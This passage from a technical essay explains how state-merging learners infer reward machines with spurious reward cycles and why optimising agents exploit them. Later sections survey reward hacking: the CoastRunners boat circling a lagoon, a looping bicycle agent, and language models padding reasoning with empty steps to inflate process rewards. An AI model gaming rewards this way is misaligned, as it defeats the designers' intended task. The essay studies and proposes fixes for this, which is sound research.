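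Every merge in these four runs was accepted without comparing any rewards, because the two nodes had no recorded event in common or one of them was a leaf. Counting matching rewards, as EDSM does, would therefore give both the correct and incorrect merges a score of zero.

Suppose the agent records a fifth trace, k, c, c, d, with rewards 0, 1, 0, 5. Node kcc now conflicts with the root, because d gives 5 at kcc and 0 at the root. But no trace has yet tried d with the key in hand and the chest shut, so kcc joins state 2. This merge creates the two-step loop c, c and again assigns a reward of 5 to k, d. Node kcc stays in state 2 until the agent adds the trace k, d with a reward of 0. It then conflicts with state 2 as well and ends up in state 3, and every defined entry is correct.

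Three of the traces that did this (c; d; and k, d) have at most two events. Soubki and Heinz's experiments suggest that short sequences matter in general. The shortest training string in their benchmark had 20 symbols. When they added fewer than 1,000 strings of 1 to 19 symbols for each language, RPNI's average accuracy on the smallest training set rose from 58.9% to 74.4%, compared with 65.0% on 100,000 long strings alone. They attribute this to the short strings in the sample RPNI needs to identify a language. An agent trying to earn reward has little reason to produce similarly short traces in the room, because they earn nothing there.

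Recording how each trace ended would not prevent the harmful merges in the four runs. Parac and colleagues sort traces into goal traces, dead-end traces (which end in failure) and incomplete traces (which simply stop). Under that scheme, k, c, d is a goal trace, d is a dead end, and c and k, c, c are incomplete. These labels separate the nodes where episodes end from all the others, but the episode is still going on at nodes k, kc and kcc, so the labels would not keep them apart.

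The same merging error can occur outside rooms with chests. Von Berg and Aichernig tested several merging methods on a model of a car alarm with two inputs, one that locks or unlocks the car and one that opens or closes the doors. The alarm failed 10% of the time to register a door closing while the car was locked. Given 200 random traces of 10 to 20 inputs, the standard method for probabilistic systems merged too aggressively and produced a model that was one state off. They call this a known problem when data are scarce. A version with evidence scores came closer, but its model still had a loop from the initial state to itself, which is wrong because every input changes either the lock or the doors. This system has no rewards, so the loop is only a modelling error, but in a reward machine the same loop on a rewarded event would be a reward cycle.

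### Why the smallest machine has the same loop

An exact search for the smallest consistent machine makes the same error as RPNI in the third sample, even though it does not depend on RPNI's fixed merge order. RPNI's greedy merging in that order therefore does not fully explain these mistakes.

The sample consists of the sequence k, c, d with rewards 0, 1, 5; c alone with reward 0; and d alone with reward 0. In any machine that fits this sample, let p be the start state, q the state after k, and r the state after k and then c.

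1. The event c gives 0 in p and 1 in q, so p and q are different states. One state is therefore not enough.
2. The event d gives 0 in p and 5 in r, so p and r are different states.
3. If the machine has only two states, r is not p, so r must be q.
4. The event c therefore leads from q back to q and gives 1 each time.
5. Since r is q, the event d gives 5 in q, directly after k.

RPNI found a consistent machine with two states, so the minimum is two. Every two-state machine that fits the sample has both the loop on c and the skip to the door, though the solver can vary some other parts, such as the next state after c at the start. The true machine has three states, so a search for the minimum never reaches it.

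The second sample is hardly better, because the state after k, c may be either p or q. If it is p, then k, c is a loop that gives a reward of 1 per lap, and if it is q, then c is a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step. An exact solver therefore has to return one of these two reward cycles.

In general, if a trace passes through n different stages and the machine that fits it has fewer than n states, at least two of those stages must share a state, and the stretch of the trace between them becomes a loop. If the rewards on that stretch have a positive sum, the loop is a reward cycle. In the room, the trace k, c, d passes through three stages before the agent leaves, so a machine with one or two states must contain a loop. The only stretch without a reward is the first step, k, and the trace c with reward 0 rules out a loop there. Every other possible loop includes the rewarded step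 of opening the chest.

Minimality is a reasonable criterion, since a learner needs some reason to prefer one consistent machine to another. Xu and colleagues describe the preference for fewer states as a form of Occam's razor and call it crucial for their convergence proof. But the proof applies only in the limit, after the agent has explored every label sequence it can produce up to a sufficient length, and the learner may infer any number of wrong machines before then. The guarantee from Wu and colleagues does not cover the third sample either, because nodes k and kc belong to different stages but have no recorded conflict.

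Knowing the correct number of states in advance would not be enough either. In the fourth sample, the root, node k and node kc all conflict with one another, so the minimum rises to three, which is correct. But the traces don't determine where c leads from state 1 or state 3. Each transition has three possible targets, which gives nine combinations without counting the choices for undefined transitions. All nine fit the four traces with the minimum number of states, but only one matches the room. Some of the other eight contain errors that RPNI avoided. For example, if c leads from state 1 to state 3, the agent can try the locked chest without a key and then leave with a reward of 5.

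### Three kinds of error

The false rewards in these machines come in three kinds. In a repeated reward, a rewarded event leads back to the state it came from, so the next occurrence of that event earns the reward again. In a re-entered stage, the machine returns to an earlier stage, and the agent has to repeat some steps before it earns the reward again. Both are spurious reward cycles. The third kind, a skipped prerequisite, needs no cycle, because the agent can earn a false reward by following a path once without completing a required step.

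A single merge may cause more than one kind of error, as merging nodes k and kc did in the third sample. How much reward an agent earns from each error depends on the agent's discount factor and the maximum episode length.

| Error | Merge behind it | Example in the room | Inferred total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated payment | A node joins its direct successor across a rewarded event | Nodes k and kc (3 traces): k, c, c, c | 3 | 1 |
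| Re-entered stage | A node joins an ancestor two or more events back, with a reward in between | Node kc and the root (2 traces): k, c, k, c | 2 | 1 |
| Re-entered stage, through a leaf | A leaf joins an earlier stage because it has no recorded events to compare | Node kcc and the root (4 traces): k, c, c, k, c, c | 2 | 1 |
| Skipped prerequisite | An early node joins a later one and takes on a reward recorded only there | Nodes k and kc (3 traces): k, d | 5 | 0 |

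## Why the distinguishing traces are missing

Six short traces would have prevented every wrong merge in the room with the key, the chest and the door. Most of them record an agent doing something pointless, such as opening a chest that is already open. Ordinary training rarely produces such traces, and data preparation often deletes the few that occur.

### What a sufficient set contains

A distinguishing continuation is a sequence of labels that earns different rewards from two stages. In the room, a single c or d is enough to tell any two stages apart.

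A characteristic sample is a set of traces from which the inference algorithm infers the true machine, and still does so when any number of other correct traces are added. The second condition excludes samples that give the right answer by luck.

The sample has to visit every state and use every transition, as do the structure-complete traces that DB-RPNI needs. It needs distinguishing continuations only for the wrong merges that the algorithm might try after one of those transitions, and each continuation must be recorded at both nodes.

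A machine with n states and m labels has n × m transitions, each with at most n − 1 wrong partners, so the sample can stay small. The room has nine transitions, and six traces are enough for RPNI with the order of comparisons used earlier.

| Trace | Rewards | Discounted return | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | The chest pays nothing without the key |
| d | 0 | 0 | Leaving at the start pays nothing |
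| k, d | 0, 0 | 0 | Leaving with only the key pays nothing |
| k, k, c | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | Taking the key twice changes nothing |
| k, c, k, d | 0, 1, 0, 5 | 4.545 | Taking the key again leaves the chest open |
| k, c, c, d | 0, 1, 0, 5 | 4.545 | The chest pays once and stays open |

The best run, k, c, d, returns 4.95. It is not on the list because the last two traces already show everything it does, so an agent that always acts optimally records none of the six. Longer traces could combine some of these tests, but at least three are necessary because the agent has to try the door from each stage and every attempt ends the episode. Two of those three attempts give up the reward of 5.

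A learner cannot check its own data for gaps. For example, the single trace k, c, d is a characteristic sample for a different task, in which the chest always gives a reward of 1 and the door a reward of 5. The one-state machine that RPNI infers from this trace would be correct for that task.

Experiments also show how much of the evidence comes from unsuccessful runs. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) presents ISA, which alternates between training an agent and inferring an automaton of the task's subgoals. ISA uses a logic-based learner instead of state merging, and it stores only the traces that contradict its current automaton. On an office grid, a task with four subgoals required about 54 stored traces on average. Fewer than two reached the goal, about 16 ended in failure, and 36 stopped partway.

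### Episodes that end too soon

Many training environments end the episode when the agent succeeds, so no trace shows what a repeated step would earn. If the room's episodes ended when the chest opened, the node after k, c would always be a leaf, and RPNI would merge it with the start, creating the k, c loop. The loop would be harmless as long as every later episode also ended when the chest opened, but an agent that used the machine in a longer episode could repeat k, c for more reward.

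Gaon and Brafman tested a robot on a grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to put in a basket. A trial ended after 60 steps or when the robot had finished all four jobs. One version of the task rewarded every fruit picked after the stains were gone, and another rewarded only the first, after a delay of three steps. Apart from the delay, a trace with one pick fits both rules, so the robot has to pick a second fruit to reveal whether the reward repeats.

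Learning algorithms can also cut a trace short. When an event contradicts ISA's current automaton, ISA stores the trace, infers a new automaton and ends the episode, so the stored trace stops at that event. In the room, the same rule would shorten k, c, c, d to k, c, c, the trace that removed one loop and created another in the fourth sample.

A time limit can end every episode before the agent reaches the later stages. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that when episodes were limited to 100 steps, agents on the four-subgoal task reached the goal in only 9 of 20 runs, even with 100 different grids to practise on. ISA infers nothing until it has one successful trace.

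### Policies that keep to one path

An agent that learns while it collects data has a further problem, because its data depend on what it has already learned. Gaon and Brafman describe how Q-learning reinforces the actions along a rewarded path, so the agent tends to repeat that path. Repeating it is partly desirable because the reward depends on the whole path, but it also prevents the agent from collecting good data for automaton learning. Random effects in the environment help somewhat by pushing the agent onto other paths.

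The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time, and this works well in the room. An agent that follows the best policy but picks a random event 10% of the time would record all six traces in about 80 episodes on average. But the room is unusually easy because every event takes one step. On a grid with four possible moves, the informative event might be five steps away in a direction the agent's policy never takes. Each necessary move would then have a probability of 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025, and five in a row would have a probability of about one in 100 million.

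Gaon and Brafman distinguish exploring actions from exploring traces. They also tested R-max, an algorithm that assumes any action it hasn't tried enough will earn the maximum reward. This leads the agent to try every action in every state of the environment, but not every order of events. In one robot task with two separate history-dependent rewards, Q-learning combined with EDSM settled on a policy that earned only one of them. Gaon and Brafman suspect that finding one reward strongly biases the search for others.

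The same bias affects when a learner reconsiders its machine. The method of Parac and colleagues infers a new machine when the agent produces a trace that the current one probably does not accept, and ISA has a similar trigger. This saves a lot of computation, but if the policy only produces traces that fit the current machine, the learner can keep a wrong machine indefinitely.

### Demonstrators who make no mistakes

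Demonstrations lack the distinguishing traces from the start. Someone showing how to empty the chest and leave would take the key, open the chest and go. They would have no reason to try the lock without the key or to open the chest twice.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) avoids missing traces by assuming an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The learner sees the expert's choices but no rewards. Because of the bonus, every action has some chance of occurring in every situation, so every possible sequence of labels eventually appears. An expert who always took the single best action would not provide that coverage.

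Even this expert's behaviour can fail to distinguish task stages. In one example, a robot has to stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random in both cases. When up to four machine states were allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. A three-state machine also fitted, although the true one has four.

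### Evidence lost before inference

Some distinguishing traces occur but never reach the inference algorithm in a useful form. The most common reason is trace compression, which deletes repeated labels and so turns k, c, c, d into k, c, d. This removes the direct evidence about whether an event should be rewarded again.

Researchers compress traces because inference can be impractical otherwise. On a task of fetching coffee and mail, ISA's inference took 19 seconds with compression and more than 9,300 seconds without it. The average stored trace had 4 observations with compression and 78 without it. On the four-subgoal task, more than half of the runs without compression timed out or produced no automaton.

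There are two main ways to compress a trace. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues first remove steps where nothing happened, then collapse consecutive identical observations into one. Two attempts to open the chest therefore become a single c even if the agent walked around the room in between. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues remove only consecutive duplicates, so they would keep the two attempts separate if the steps between them had a different label. They also always keep the first observation, which is recorded before the agent acts.

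The versions also differ in how they use the finished automaton. ISA skips repeated observations while the agent is acting, so the automaton's state doesn't change on a repeat. With the same filter, the faulty loop on c from the third sample would not give reward for c, c, c. The k, c loop from the second sample would still give reward, since no event in that loop occurs twice in a row.

Toro Icarte and colleagues run their machine on uncompressed events, which it never saw in training. To prevent unintended moves, they add a constraint:

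if δ(u′, ℓ) = u, then δ(u, ℓ) = u.

Under this constraint, a label that leads into a state cannot also lead from it to a different state. This would have ruled out the faulty machine from the fourth sample, where one c leads into state 3 and the next leads out of it. But the constraint does not cover rewards. The machine from the third sample satisfies it because c leads from state 2 back to state 2, yet each repetition gives a reward of 1. The true machine also stays in the same state when c repeats, but gives a reward of 0.

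Compression is safe when repetition makes no difference. On a four-room patrol task, Shehab and colleagues recovered the true machine with or without the assumption that repeats don't matter. The assumption reduced the number of constraints from about 168,000 to 7,000. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn against compression for tasks such as observing something twice in a row. The same caution applies to rewards that are given only once.

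Gaon and Brafman removed evidence in other ways to keep their automata small. They gradually shortened traces toward the length of the shortest successful one, which is three events in the room. That would cut the final d from both k, c, k, d and k, c, c, d, removing the proof that the chest is still open. They also kept at most 1,000 unsuccessful traces, discarding the oldest first.

Actions that had no effect, such as trying to pick a fruit that wasn't there, were ignored when the automaton was inferred. Trying the chest without the key and opening it a second time also have no effect. If the room's data were filtered the same way, only the traces `d` and `k, d` in the table would survive intact.

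### Traces that cannot occur

Sometimes the environment rules out the necessary trace. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues discuss this as the problem of learning from positive examples only. They count every trace that an agent can observe, including failures, as a positive example. A negative example would be a trace that can't happen.

Their simplest case is a task of getting coffee and taking it to the office, with an added observation g that appears when the agent reaches the goal. A successful trace then contains coffee, followed by the office and g together. The smallest automaton that fits ignores the coffee and the office and accepts as soon as g appears. No observable trace contradicts it, because g never appears without success. The automaton always detects success correctly, but it doesn't guide the agent toward it.

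Ruling it out would require knowing that g cannot appear alone at the start. Because that trace is impossible, the agent can't observe it by acting and would have to work out or guess what the environment forbids. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that learning a model of the environment's transitions and exploring better might help. Their inference software already accepts negative examples, so the difficulty is finding them.

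Another of their examples, an office grid, needs no special observation. The agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee machine. Every trace that includes the office therefore includes coffee first, so the inferred automaton requires only the office.

The same thing would happen if the chest stood behind a gate that needed the key. The trace c would be impossible, and RPNI would merge u0 with u1. The resulting machine would reward opening the chest even without the key. It would still be correct in that room, as Xu and colleagues' point about impossible sequences implies. In the original room, however, it would give a total reward of 6 for c, d, when the true reward is 0.

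Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce this risk by training on many randomly generated grids at once, usually 50. A larger set can also include cases that a smaller one lacks. Coffee and the office shared a location in at least one of their 50 grids but in none of the first 10, so one step could complete both parts of the task only in the larger set.

Some versions of Gaon and Brafman's method use L\*, an algorithm that asks for particular traces. If the agent fails to produce a requested trace after a fixed number of attempts, these versions record it as unrewarded. This supplies evidence about impossible traces, but it can also mislabel a rewarded trace that is possible but hard to produce.

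### How much observation is enough

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that their search criterion favours a correct machine as the number and length of the traces go to infinity, provided that every action always has at least some minimum probability. Real data sets are finite, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

Shehab and colleagues give a finite answer to how long the observed sequences must be. Their evidence is pairs of label sequences after which the expert acts differently in the same environment state, so the two sequences in a pair must lead to different machine states. They call these pairs negative examples, although both sequences can occur.

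If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u_max, it is enough to know the expert's behaviour after every possible sequence of up to

|S| · u_max²

labels. The proof runs the true machine and the inferred one side by side:

1. At any moment, the environment is in one of |S| states and each machine is in one of at most u_max states, so there are at most |S| · u_max² combinations.
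2. A longer sequence must visit some combination twice.
3. Cutting out the part between the two visits leaves the final combination unchanged.
4. Any disagreement between the machines that appears after a long sequence therefore also appears after a short one.

The resulting machine explains the expert's behaviour in that environment as well as the true machine does, but the two may differ on sequences that can't occur there.

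The same counting argument applies to rewards in the room. The environment has only one state (|S| = 1), so with at most three machine states the bound is nine events. Checking every possible trace of up to nine events would take 1,023 episodes, but the six traces in the table have at most four events each.

The bound is also far above the depth the experiments needed. In the patrol task, which has 16 environment states and four machine states, the bound is 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. Shehab and colleagues used a depth of 9 when they put a hallway between the rooms, because the agent had to pass through it between stages.

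In their 2026 work on active inference, Shehab and colleagues prove the same bound for a learner that doesn't know the labels either and sees only the environment's states. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so even a small depth can still mean a lot of data. On a patrol task, considering every trajectory up to depth 9 produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes.

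Most of that data is redundant. If a longer trajectory leaves the true machine in the state it had already reached, the extra steps cannot rule out any remaining candidate. The active method therefore looks for pairs of trajectories that some candidate machines send to the same state and others send to different states, ideally with an even split. It then checks how the expert acts after each trajectory. If the expert acts differently, every candidate that sends both to the same state is wrong.

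Shehab and colleagues tested the active method on a warehouse task in which a robot repeatedly picks up and drops off items while avoiding a danger zone. At depth 3, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the data, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With up to 250 queries at each further depth, the better of two settings found the true machine by depth 12 in all 15 trials. Querying randomly chosen pairs had ruled out almost no candidates by depth 20. But the active method requires knowing what the expert would do after any trajectory it selects, which a fixed collection of recorded runs cannot provide.

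## What an optimising agent does with the cycle

The rewards of the third machine, which RPNI inferred from three correct traces, do not favour the intended plan of taking the key, opening the chest once and leaving. An agent that maximises them either opens the chest forever or leaves with the chest shut, depending on its discount factor. The calculations below assume that the agent learns or plans from the machine's rewards and cannot take undefined transitions.

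### The best plan in the third machine

Once the agent has the key, the machine is in state 2. There d gives 5 and ends the episode, while c gives 1 and leads back to state 2. Let V be the best discounted return from that state. Then

V = max(5, 1 + γV).

Opening the chest forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 5 only when γ is above 0.8.

The intended plan is worth 1 + 5γ from state 2, which we can rewrite as

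1 + 5γ = (1 − γ) · 1/(1 − γ) + γ · 5.

The intended plan's return is a weighted average of the returns from opening forever and from leaving at once. It cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the intended plan is never strictly best. At γ = 0.8 all three plans tie.

The next table gives the machine's discounted return for each plan, counted from the start of the episode.

| γ | k, d | k, c, d | k, then c forever |
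|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 3.15 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 9.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.89 | 99.00 |

Only k, c, d earns the same return in the real room as in the machine. In the real room, k, d earns nothing, and endless opening earns γ because only the first opening is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, the agent therefore passes up the 4.95 it could earn from k, c, d to pursue the machine's 9, and receives 0.9. An agent that picks events at random does slightly better, with an expected return of 0.97.

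Making the agent less patient does not help. With a discount factor below 0.8, it stops looping but uses the machine's other error, which lets it skip a prerequisite, and it earns nothing.

A policy that depends only on the machine's state also cannot reliably follow the intended plan, because the plan requires c on the first visit to state 2 and d on the second, and such a policy must treat both visits alike. Mixing the two actions at random is a poor substitute. With γ = 0.9, the best mixture opens the chest about 79% of the time and earns about 3.04 in the real room. If the agent could see whether the chest was open, it could carry out the intended plan, but the machine's rewards would still favour looping.

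Q-learning reaches the same answer gradually. Suppose the agent already knows that d is worth 5 in state 2, and that each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first update for c gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is the correct value of opening the chest in the real task. The second update uses 5.5 as the value of the next state, although the open chest is worth only 5 in the true machine, and the estimate rises to 5.95. Later updates give 6.36, then 6.72, and approach 10.

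### When another lap beats finishing

The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length. Suppose one lap takes m steps and gives the rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₘ, starting from a state where the agent could also leave the loop and finish. Let F be the discounted return from finishing, and let

L = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(m−1) rₘ

be the discounted reward for one lap. An agent that goes round once more and then finishes gets L + γ^m F. The extra lap is worthwhile if this exceeds F, which means

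**L > (1 − γ^m) F.**

The right-hand side is the value the agent loses by finishing m steps later. After an extra lap, the agent is back in the same state with the same choice, so if one more lap is worthwhile, the next one is too, and the best plan never finishes. Looping forever is worth L/(1 − γ^m), and comparing that with F gives the same condition. If the agent can leave the loop at several points, the condition must hold at each one.

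As γ approaches 1, the cost of delay shrinks to zero while L approaches the plain sum of the lap's rewards. Every cycle with a positive total therefore beats finishing if the agent is patient enough. For γ close to 1, the threshold is roughly

1 − γ ≈ R/(mF),

where R is the undiscounted reward for a lap. Small errors are enough. With γ = 0.99, a false reward on a one-step loop only has to exceed 1% of the value of finishing.

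The fourth machine has a longer loop, k, c, c, which gives a reward of 1 every three steps. The agent can finish from state 3, just after opening the chest, for 5. A lap from there consists of c, k, c with rewards 0, 0, 1, so L = γ². The loop wins if

γ² > 5(1 − γ³), or 5γ³ + γ² − 5 > 0,

which is true above about γ = 0.938. The rough formula gives 1 − 1/15, or about 0.933.

The table applies the condition to all four machines from the room.

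| Machine | Loop | Loop wins above | Best plan at γ = 0.9 | Return from machine | Return from room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trace | c | 0.8 | c forever | 10 | 0 |
| 2 traces | k, c | 0.905 | d | 5 | 0 |
| 3 traces | c, after k | 0.8 | k, then c forever | 9 | 0.9 |
| 4 traces | k, c, c | 0.938 | k, c, d | 4.95 | 4.95 |

With γ = 0.9, the fourth machine leads to the right behaviour even though it contains a spurious reward cycle. With γ = 0.95, the loop is worth 6.66 and the intended plan 5.46, so the agent loops instead and earns 0.95 in the real room. A developer who tested the machine at 0.9 and later raised the discount factor would see a working agent fail even though the machine hadn't changed.

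More data can also lower the threshold above which looping beats finishing. Adding the fifth trace, k, c, c, d, shortens the loop to c, c and lowers the threshold to about 0.905.

### Episodes with a time limit

Many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the limit is 20 and there is no discounting. In the third machine, the best plan is to take the key, open the chest 18 times and leave on the last step, which earns 18 + 5 = 23. The intended plan earns 6. With a limit of H steps the best total is H + 3, so looping beats the intended plan whenever the limit allows at least one extra step.

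In the real room, this agent receives 1 for the first opening and 5 for the door. Its true total is 6, the same as for the intended plan, but it takes 20 steps instead of three. Comparing only undiscounted totals would not reveal the problem.

That plan requires knowing which step is the last. An agent that sees only the machine's state cannot time its exit, so it has to choose between leaving for a reward of 5 and opening the chest on all 19 remaining steps for a predicted reward of 19. It chooses the chest and receives a reward of 1 in the actual room.

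The fourth machine's longer loop yields less reward here. Five laps followed by k, c, d take 18 steps and give 5 for the laps, 1 for the last opening and 5 for the door. The total of 11 is still well above 6.

### Loops that people wrote

Agents were repeating cycles to collect reward long before anyone inferred reward machines. The best-known cases come from reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster.

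Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Riding away from the goal was not penalised, so the agent gained reward on part of each loop and lost none on the rest. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead describe a bonus for staying balanced, but in that version too the agent can ride in circles while the bonus builds up.

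*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar problem with a soccer robot. The robot received a reward for touching the ball, since a team needs the ball to score. Touching it repeatedly was easier than scoring and, over time, earned more reward. In the terms used above, m was tiny, so each touch barely delayed a goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

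DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This reading is slightly generous because, according to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The distinction does not affect the loop, since a lap in the lagoon gained more reward than the resulting delay lost.

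### Recent cases

Agents still collect the same reward repeatedly. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) rewarded their agent whenever its creatures regained health. Fully healing one creature earned 2.5, compared with 2 for winning an important battle or completing a step of the story. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone 94% of the time but never reached the second. Pleines and colleagues attribute this failure to exploitation of the healing reward.

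Such exploitation is possible because the formula rewards gains in health without penalising losses, so losing health and recovering it forms a cycle with a positive total reward. The same agent's exploration reward has no such cycle because it counts each map position only once per episode. The discount factor was 0.997, so repeating even a 100-step loop is worth more than finishing if each lap earns more than about 26% of the reward for finishing.

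Language models offer a closer parallel to the chest. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used two kinds of reward to train models to solve maths problems. One was for a correct final answer, and the other came from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. The weights were 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step, which happens to resemble the weighting in the room.

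The model learned to add steps that didn't help solve the problem. In one answer, about the tenth term of a number sequence, the last steps each contained a single word or an emoji. These steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, while the opening steps scored more than 0.9. Because even the low scores were positive, each extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps add as much as a correct answer.

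On the MATH benchmark, the untrained model answered 24.9% of problems correctly. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%. With the step rewards added, accuracy was 11.16% after the first pass through the training data and fell further with later passes. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by inserting repeated or meaningless steps into correct solutions, which raised the reward substantially.

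The scorer gives a positive mark for a step that repeats earlier work, much as the third machine rewards opening a chest that is already open. This is not strictly a closed path, because a growing text never returns to exactly the same state.

Other groups have since encountered the same problem. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two methods of scoring steps produced rapidly rising rewards, repetitive text and falling accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its process reward while its reward for correct outcomes fell. The researchers then instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

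*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to adding up step rewards. When rewards were summed, its model produced more steps that only resembled thinking and fewer that attempted a solution. The paper proposes scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead, so that adding a step can never raise the score.

### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that cannot cause these loops. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called the potential, for every state s. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

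γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), whose last term cancels the first term of the step before. Every intermediate potential disappears in this way, and the whole run adds

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the first of these terms vanishes in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make it vanish by setting the potential of the final state to 0. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

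The room makes a convenient test. Give the starting stage u0 a potential of 0, the stage with the key (u1) a potential of 1, the stage with the open chest (u2) a potential of 2, and the end a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are:

- 0.9 for taking the key
- 0.8 for opening the chest
- −2 for leaving with the chest open
- −0.2 for trying the chest again once it is open

Over k, c, d, these discounted rewards sum to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. Over k, c, c, d, they also sum to 0, because the extra step's negative reward exactly offsets the gain from delaying the −2. The early rewards guide the agent toward the chest, and later negative rewards cancel them completely.

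Without discounting, the extra reward for a step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The total around a closed path is zero because the agent returns to the potential it started with. The third machine's loop on c starts and ends in state 2, so Φ(2) − Φ(2) would have to equal 1, which is impossible for any potential.

With discounting, a self-loop earns −(1 − γ)Φ(2), which equals 1 if γ = 0.9 and Φ(2) = −10. But taking the key would then earn 0.9 × (−10) = −9, exactly cancelling the 9 that endless opening is worth from the start. The third machine gives 0 for taking the key, so nothing offsets the reward from its loop.

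Jenner and colleagues provide a test for such cases. They call a reward function conservative if all infinite runs from the same state have the same return, and they prove that the conservative functions are exactly the bounded potential-based ones. To apply the test to the room, we run the true machine and the third machine side by side and subtract the true rewards from the inferred ones, which gives the false reward. After k, c, the agent can leave, for a false return of 0, or open the chest forever, for a false reward of 1 per step and a return of 10. These returns differ, so the false reward is not conservative.

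Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward can change the best policy unless something more is known about the environment. Their proof allowed for every possible transition between states. Jenner and colleagues require only that, whenever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them, as in the room. The converse guarantees that such a reward changes the best policy in some task with those transitions, but not necessarily in every one. For example, the fourth machine's false reward leaves the best plan unchanged when γ = 0.9.

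Gao and colleagues repaired their step rewards in a similar way. Their Delta method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, so the rewards sum to the first step's score. Adding steps therefore no longer increases the total, though the method is not quite neutral between policies because the model writes the first step. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. No step can then have a positive reward, so positive cycles are impossible. With both methods, accuracy on MATH reached 31.44%, slightly above the 30.58% from rewarding correct answers alone.

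### How an inferred loop differs

For the agent, the loop on the chest and the boat's loop in the lagoon are the same problem. Each gives a local reward on a closed path, and even an agent with a working optimiser stays on that path whenever a lap earns more reward than the delay loses.

The faults have different origins, however. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour and distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that break constraints their designers took for granted. The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat belong to the first group. People wrote or adopted reward rules that rewarded every lap. In the room, the task's rule and every recorded reward are correct. The inference algorithm added the loop when it merged two stages, so checking the rule or the data for mistakes would not reveal it.

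The boat also had to find its lagoon by playing, and the score it collected there was real. An agent planning with the third machine can assign a value of 9 to opening the chest endlessly, even though none of the three traces contains a second attempt to open it.

Potential-based shaping does not directly fix the problem either. It works on bonuses that a designer has added and can replace. Shaping rewards can also come from a learned automaton, as *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) showed, but the 1 for opening the chest is part of the task itself. Turning it into a difference of potentials would remove the loop, but the agent would also lose 1 at the door, so k, c, d would total 5 instead of 6.

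## When the false reward is really paid

The calculations above assume that the agent learns from the inferred machine's rewards. Some learning algorithms work this way because the agent has no other source of reward, but many use the machine differently. In some of these, the environment supplies every reward and the machine only tracks the stage. A few keep the environment's rewards and use the machine to add bonuses for progress.

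The difference matters most the second time the agent goes around a false loop. In the third machine, once the agent has the key, every c gives a reward of 1, although the room rewards only the first opening.

| Source of the reward | Reward for a second c | What contradicts the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0 | The machine predicted 1 |
| Machine | 1 | Nothing in the rewards |
| Environment plus bonuses | 0 plus any bonus | The missing reward, but not the bonus |

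### A machine that only supplies memory

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. It works in a cycle:

1. The agent runs an episode, choosing its actions from the Q-values for the current machine state, and records the labels and the real rewards.
2. JIRP compares the recorded rewards with those of the hypothesis machine, the one it currently believes in.
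3. If they differ anywhere, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
4. It infers a new machine from the stored counterexamples, and the agent continues with that one.

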